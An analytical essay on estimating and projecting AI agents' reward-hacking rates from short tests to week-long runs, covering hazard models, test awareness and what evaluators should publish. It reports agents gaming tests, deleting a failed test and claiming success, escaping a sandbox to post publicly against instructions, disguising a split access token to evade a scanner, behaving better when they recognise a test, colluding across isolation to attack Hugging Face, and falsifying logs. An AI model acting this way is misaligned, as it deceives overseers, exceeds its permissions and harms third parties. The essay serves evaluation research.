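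For KernelBench, the public score was the speed of the program on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a full AI model with that program built in. The study labelled a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private one did not. The hacking rate rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

A constant hazard that produced hacks in 26.4% of tasks within ten steps would produce them in 95% within 100. The regression gives b = 0.45, well below 1. If each newly labelled task were a first hack, the hazard would average 3.0% per step over the first ten steps and 0.6% over the next 90.

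The tasks are the same at every step, so the result can't come from longer tasks being harder. But some programs may be much easier to hack than others, which would lower b even if each had a constant hazard. The label also describes a program's current state, not an event, so a program that counts as hacked at step 10 can stop counting later if the agent finds a real improvement. And a program that runs faster alone but doesn't speed up training may be an honest attempt at optimization that failed.

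The study also tested whether the agents cheated less if they reviewed their own work for signs of hacking. On KernelBench, a review after every improvement in the public score lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. This suggests that events during a run can affect whether an agent hacks, which wouldn't happen if the agent had irrevocably decided at the start. On ALE-Bench, however, the same reviews coincided with an increase from 44.1% to 64.8%.

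*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar design to compare successive versions of an agent that rewrote its own harness, and found that later versions hacked less. This is a difference between versions of the agent, so it isn't evidence about the hazard within a run.

### METR's missing comparison

METR's figure of at least 16% for tasks over eight hours would be more informative beside a matching figure for shorter tasks, but METR's progress report doesn't give one. The 0.7% figure for o3 on HCAST is no substitute, because o3 is an older model and the figure covers all runs, regardless of task length.

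Even a figure that matched the prediction would need careful interpretation, because METR divides by apparent successes rather than all runs. In the earlier example, the agent cheated equally often on short and long tasks, yet the share of apparent successes that involved cheating rose from 6.5% to 15.6%. If those tasks took one hour and eight hours, the regression would give b of about 0.4 instead of the true value of zero. To avoid this bias, METR would need to publish the share of all runs with an attempted hack at each task length.

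METR reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. This is consistent with agents cheating when honest work fails, but it concerns the difficulty of tasks rather than their length.

### When the first hack happens

The timing of hacks within runs is a more direct test. If agents decide at the start to cheat, their plans to do so should appear right away. If the hazard is constant and hacks are rare, first hacks should be spread evenly over the run. If failure drives cheating, first hacks should come late.

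In METR's prompt test, o3 planned a hack in its first output in 70% to 95% of 20 runs, depending on the prompt, so the decision to cheat seems to come at the start. If the hazard stayed at 70% per output, 97% of runs would contain a plan to cheat by the third output, and almost no longer run would be honest. But the test covered only one task and couldn't detect later decisions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes the opposite pattern. The model typically tried several general solutions, ran the tests and debugged its code. After repeated failures, it sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers for particular tests, or changed the tests. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and the two patterns are compatible. An agent that sees an easy hack at the start may use it right away, while another may look for one only when it is stuck.

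More recent research by Anthropic suggests a mechanism for cheating under pressure. Researchers identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to desperation, without assuming that the model feels anything. When they strengthened these patterns, the model became more likely to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve. This shows that the state can cause cheating, but not how often repeated failure produces that state in ordinary runs.

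*BenchShield* (September 2026) has newer data on timing. In its 314 runs with hacks, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run. Among attempts that succeeded, the median first success came at 76%. A constant hazard would put the median first attempt at 50% if hacks were rare, and earlier if they were common. If hacks were rare and followed a Weibull curve, a median of 60% would correspond to b = 1.4.

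That value depends on when the runs end. Suppose an agent would need 100 steps to finish honestly, but hacks the task at step 40 and submits at step 60. The hack then counts as 67% of the way through, although it would be only 40% of the way through an honest run. A constant hazard could therefore produce hacks that appear late if agents tend to submit soon after cheating.

Some agents may also have planned to cheat long before they tried, since agents in *BenchShield* began looking for weaknesses early in the run. The collection also mixes spontaneous hacks with ones that researchers had prompted, so the timing of its hacks may not match that in ordinary work.

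The hazard of cheating can rise over time even when failures don't accumulate. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the models that needed several games to find the hack had won some of those games, so their hazard may have risen simply because they had more time to discover it.

### Separating failure from elapsed time

An evaluator with step-by-step records can estimate b without comparing tasks of different lengths. The first step is to calculate the share of runs that are still clean after step t:

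S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), for all steps j up to t

Here dⱼ is the number of first hacks at step j, and nⱼ is the number of runs that reached step j without one. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* used to compare when different models first made a claim. If the Weibull curve fits, plotting ln(−ln S(t)) against ln t gives a straight line with slope b. For instance, if 1% of runs contain a hack by step 10 and 20% by step 100, b is 1.3.

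A rising slope still wouldn't show whether failures or elapsed time caused the increase. To separate them, the evaluator could add the number of failed attempts to the regression for the hazard at each step:

logit(hᵢ(t)) = αₜ + β · Fᵢ(t)

Fᵢ(t) is the number of failed attempts in run i before step t. If β is positive and αₜ stays flat, cheating increases with failures rather than with time itself. Each task also needs its own baseline, because a hard task can produce both more failures and more cheating.

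An experiment would give a firmer answer. Zhao recommends studying failure by running the same task at several lengths, where each version is the beginning of the next longer one. To study cheating, the experimenter would need to put the same loophole in every version, such as the planted folder that Roth and colleagues used. The experimenter could also make the test software report a false failure in randomly chosen runs. If those runs contained more hacks than the others after the same number of steps, the false failures would be the cause.

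## Projecting a measured rate to a week-long run

A cheating rate that looks negligible on short tasks can look alarming when projected over a week. Suppose an evaluator finds a reward hack in 0.7% of an agent's one-hour runs. If the agent carries the same risk in every further hour, its chance of getting through 40 hours without cheating is 0.993⁴⁰, or 75.5%, which leaves a 24.5% chance of at least one hack. Over a full calendar week of 168 hours, the chance of at least one hack is 69%.

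The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if all of the following are true:

- The evaluator's figure of 0.7% is accurate.
- The test and the week measure hours in the same way.
- An agent that hasn't cheated yet is as likely to start in the fortieth hour as in the first.
- Every task carries the same risk.
- The agent behaves in real work as it does in tests.

An error in the starting rate changes the projection almost proportionally. If the 0.7% comes from seven hacks in 1,000 runs, its 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 1.4%, and the 40-hour projection ranges from 11% to 44%. If the monitor missed half of the cheating runs, the central estimate rises from 24.5% to 43%. The starting rate must also come from runs of a known length, which rules out METR's 0.7% for o3 on HCAST.

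Over 40 separate one-hour tasks, a 24.5% chance of at least one hack corresponds to an average of 0.28 spoiled tasks, or 0.7% of the work. In a single 40-hour project, though, a faked result on the first day could invalidate all the later work that depends on it.

### Human hours and running hours

"A week" can mean a project that takes a person a working week, or an agent that runs for seven days without a break. The hour in the measured rate is ambiguous in the same way. At the average speed-up in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, an agent would finish a 40-hour human project in 4.7 hours, and in 168 hours of running it would do work that takes a person about 1,400 hours. With a constant hazard, the same 0.7% then gives four very different projections:

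| Measured rate | Project that takes a person 40 hours | Agent that runs for 168 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% per human hour | 24.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7% per hour of running time | 3.2% | 69% |

The gap between human time and running time can be far larger on the hardest projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check. Someone projecting a rate per human hour to that run would multiply it by the hours mathematicians would need for the same work, not by 30. Someone using a rate per hour of running time would multiply it by the agents' combined hours if several agents shared the work.

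### If the hazard changes during the run

The Weibull curve gives a simple way to test how much the projection depends on a constant hazard. If p₁ is the cheating rate in one-hour runs, the rate in runs of T hours is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(Tᵇ)

The table applies several values of b to the same 0.7%. The last row keeps the hazard constant but lets tasks differ.

| Assumption | 1 hour | 40 hours | 168 hours |
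|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per run (b = 0) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Falling hazard (b = 0.5) | 0.7% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| Constant hazard (b = 1) | 0.7% | 24.5% | 69% |
| Rising hazard (b = 1.2) | 0.7% | 44% | 96% |
| A tenth of tasks invite cheating, at 7% per hour | 0.7% | 9.5% | 10% |

All five rows fit the one-hour data perfectly, so measuring the overall rate in more one-hour runs could never distinguish them. Rough estimates of b from published experiments range from 0.45 to well above 1, so the values in the table are not extreme.

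Fifty 40-hour runs would help much more. The evaluator should expect about two cheating runs if b is 0.5, 12 if b is 1 and 22 if b is 1.2. These runs would take 2,000 hours of agent time, twice as much as 1,000 one-hour runs.

### If only some tasks invite cheating

In the last row of the table, the agent never cheats on nine out of ten tasks, so its rate can't rise above 10%, no matter how long the runs are.

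This ceiling applies only if a week-long run stays on one kind of task. A real project has many parts, and some may invite cheating even if most don't. Suppose the 40 hours consist of five eight-hour parts, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of inviting cheating. The chance of at least one hack is then 20%. With 40 one-hour parts, it returns to 24.5%, the same as if every task carried equal risk.

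An evaluator can look for this kind of variation in the short runs. Suppose the 1,000 one-hour runs were ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and seven runs contained a hack. If every task carried the same risk, two or more hacks would fall on the same task only about 18% of the time. If ten tasks carried all the risk, that would happen about 93% of the time. A list of the tasks the agent cheated on is therefore more useful for a projection than a more precise overall percentage.

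### What shorter evaluations can miss

Long runs can also contain kinds of cheating that never appear in short ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, found one, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

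Posting to the wrong site isn't reward hacking, but the timing matters for any projection. An evaluator could have run a 30-minute test a thousand times, found nothing, and calculated an upper bound of 0.6% per hour. That bound wouldn't apply to what the model does after an hour of trying.

In another case, which was closer to reward hacking, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a monitor that judged single actions might have missed the hack.

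OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training for this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. An instruction not to cheat may therefore lower the rate in a one-hour test but have less effect on the third day of a run. OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match real use in both run length and kind of work. Its examples are a reason to doubt a constant hazard, but it reports no rates that would support a particular value of b.

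### When an agent recognizes a test

If an agent cheats less when it thinks someone is testing it, its measured rate underestimates how often it cheats in real work. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this on a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the original prompt, but in only 7% when a line added at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

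If the runs were equally long, the line cut Fable 5.2's hazard by a factor of 5.7. An agent whose hazard in real work was 5.7 times its hazard in tests would have an 80% chance of cheating within 40 hours, instead of 24.5%.

There are good reasons not to use 5.7 as a correction factor. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment used only the most telling of several prompt changes from an earlier post because such runs are expensive. The line is far more explicit than any clue an agent would normally get, and it may have worked partly as a warning, like those Roth and colleagues added to their prompts. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line, in which case the true effect of recognizing a test is larger.

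The author originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid" in the post's title, but later changed the title, pointing readers to a comment by Tim Hua and saying the description might not be true.

Other results in the post fit the idea that Fable 5.2 responds to honeypots in particular. On a benchmark of honeypots that the author's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 cheated by moving work outside the measured part of the program and tuning its code to the test data. The author has the impression that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring about equally often. If so, Fable 5.2's lower rate on honeypots would be a poor predictor of its behavior on a real project.

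*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema finds the card's wording confusing on how common evaluation awareness is, and argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour.

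Without such an estimate, we can still calculate how much an agent's recognition of tests might matter. Suppose an agent recognizes 43% of its test runs as tests and never cheats in those, but would have cheated in them as often as in the others if it hadn't recognized them. Its rate in unrecognized runs is then 1/0.57, or 1.75, times the measured rate. The 0.7% in the example becomes 1.2%, and the 40-hour projection rises to 39%.

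*AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, placed honeypots in four production codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their developers'. Awareness of the test usually reduced scheming, meaning covert action against the developers, but some models schemed even after recognizing the test. Scheming under an assigned goal differs from reward hacking, so awareness may not reduce reward hacking by the same amount.

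### Rates from real work

Logs of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding agent sessions for Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. These are shares of sessions, which resolves the ambiguity in Rogero's summary of the study. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

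If the sessions are independent, someone who starts 20 similar sessions a week would have a 33% chance of at least one severe misrepresentation. This projection doesn't require knowing the task length, but it doesn't apply to a single session that lasts all week. In an ordinary session, a person may read the results and correct the agent before it goes further. An agent that works alone for a week doesn't get those corrections, and its early mistakes can give it more to hide.

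### Agents that share what they find

Many week-long projects will use teams of agents, and agents that can communicate can't be treated as independent trials. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

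OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents had worked out how the evaluation generated its secret answers, which let them cheat on any of the tasks. Some agents teamed up with duplicates working on the same task, so the repeated runs no longer provided separate evidence.

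One agent also directed much of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to that agent. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a participation rate of 58%, but this is a poor estimate of how readily a typical agent would join such an attack, because agents often found the message board when they were already looking for a way to cheat, and tens of thousands of others never used it.

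A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much information such a group provides. If the outcomes of any two of N agents have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

N/(1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents are worth about ten. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,200 separate trials would be about 11 times too narrow.

Sharing hacks between agents also changes the projection. Suppose ten agents each work for 40 hours, with the 0.7% hourly risk from the example. If they work separately, each has a 24.5% chance of cheating, and the chance that at least one cheats is 94%. If they share every hack and all use it, each agent's chance rises to 94%. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time could not detect this increase.

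### What evaluators should publish

Cheating rates reported for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, are hard to compare from the percentages alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Differences in models, tools, rules and detection methods could all have contributed to the gap.

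Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, publishes much of what a reader needs to examine the study. It tested 22 models once on each of 23 exercises under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. Each run was limited to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. The agents could search the web, and the basic prompt didn't forbid them to look up published solutions. The study also reports the average numbers of messages, tool calls and tokens, and includes the wording of its two stricter prompts.

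These details let us calculate the counts. Under the basic prompt, the models cheated or tried to in 167 of 506 runs (33.0%). Of these, 78 passed and 89 failed, so an audit of only the successful runs would have missed more than half of them. Under the strictest prompt, the count fell to 43 runs (8.5%).

They also show why an evaluator should publish the hazard as well as a projection. Since no run could exceed 30 minutes, the hazard was at least 0.80 per hour of running time with the basic prompt and 0.18 with the strictest one. Projected to 40 hours with a constant hazard, both give a cheating rate above 99.9%, which hides the large benefit of the strictest prompt.

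Stopping rules also affect comparisons between harnesses. Endor Labs, a software security company, ran Claude Fable 5 on the same number of tasks, 200, in Cursor's harness and in Anthropic's Claude Code. It found 29 cases of cheating in Cursor and 38 in Claude Code. But 37 runs in Cursor timed out in the initial round, compared with 15 in Claude Code, so some of the difference may come from runs that ended before the agent could cheat.

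The table lists what others need in order to normalize a rate, with examples of work that already supplies at least part of it.

| What to publish | What it is for | Where to find examples |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, successful hacks and failed attempts for each task | Confidence intervals, and separating attempts from successes | Kouremetis (overall rates that allow the counts to be recovered); *EvilGenie* (counts by agent and method) |
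| Exposure in human hours, running time, steps and tokens | Hazards in whichever unit the reader needs | Kouremetis (average tool calls and tokens); Vrdoljak and colleagues (median steps and running time) |
| Step and time of the first hack | Estimating b from the runs themselves | *BenchShield* (as a fraction of the run) |
| Stopping rules and the number of runs that reached a limit | Treating unfinished runs as censored | Kouremetis (limits); Endor Labs (timeouts) |
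| Full prompts, including any mention of a test | Separating the agent's behaviour from the effect of instructions | Roth and colleagues; peralice (the added line) |
| Results by length, difficulty, solvability and ease of cheating | Adjusting for differences in task mix | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (length and difficulty) |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate at each run length | Correcting for missed hacks and false alarms | *EvilGenie* (short runs); *The Oversight Gap* (by length, on artificial transcripts) |

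Detection accuracy by length is the hardest item to supply for week-long runs. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had also falsified part of the record, so that it showed a different command from the one the agent ran.

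The simplest way to publish most of the other items is a file with one row per run. Each row would give the task, prompt, harness, exposure in each unit, reason for stopping, and step of the first hack, if any. METR already releases the raw data and analysis code for its time horizons. If those data also had cheating labels, outsiders could apply Zhao's comparison to reward hacking.

Companies could do something similar for real use. According to The Decoder, METR has urged them to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones. To turn those logs into rates, companies would also need to record how many hours and steps their agents worked without an incident. CAISI has called on evaluators to standardize how they find and prevent cheating, and a shared format for these records would be a practical first step.
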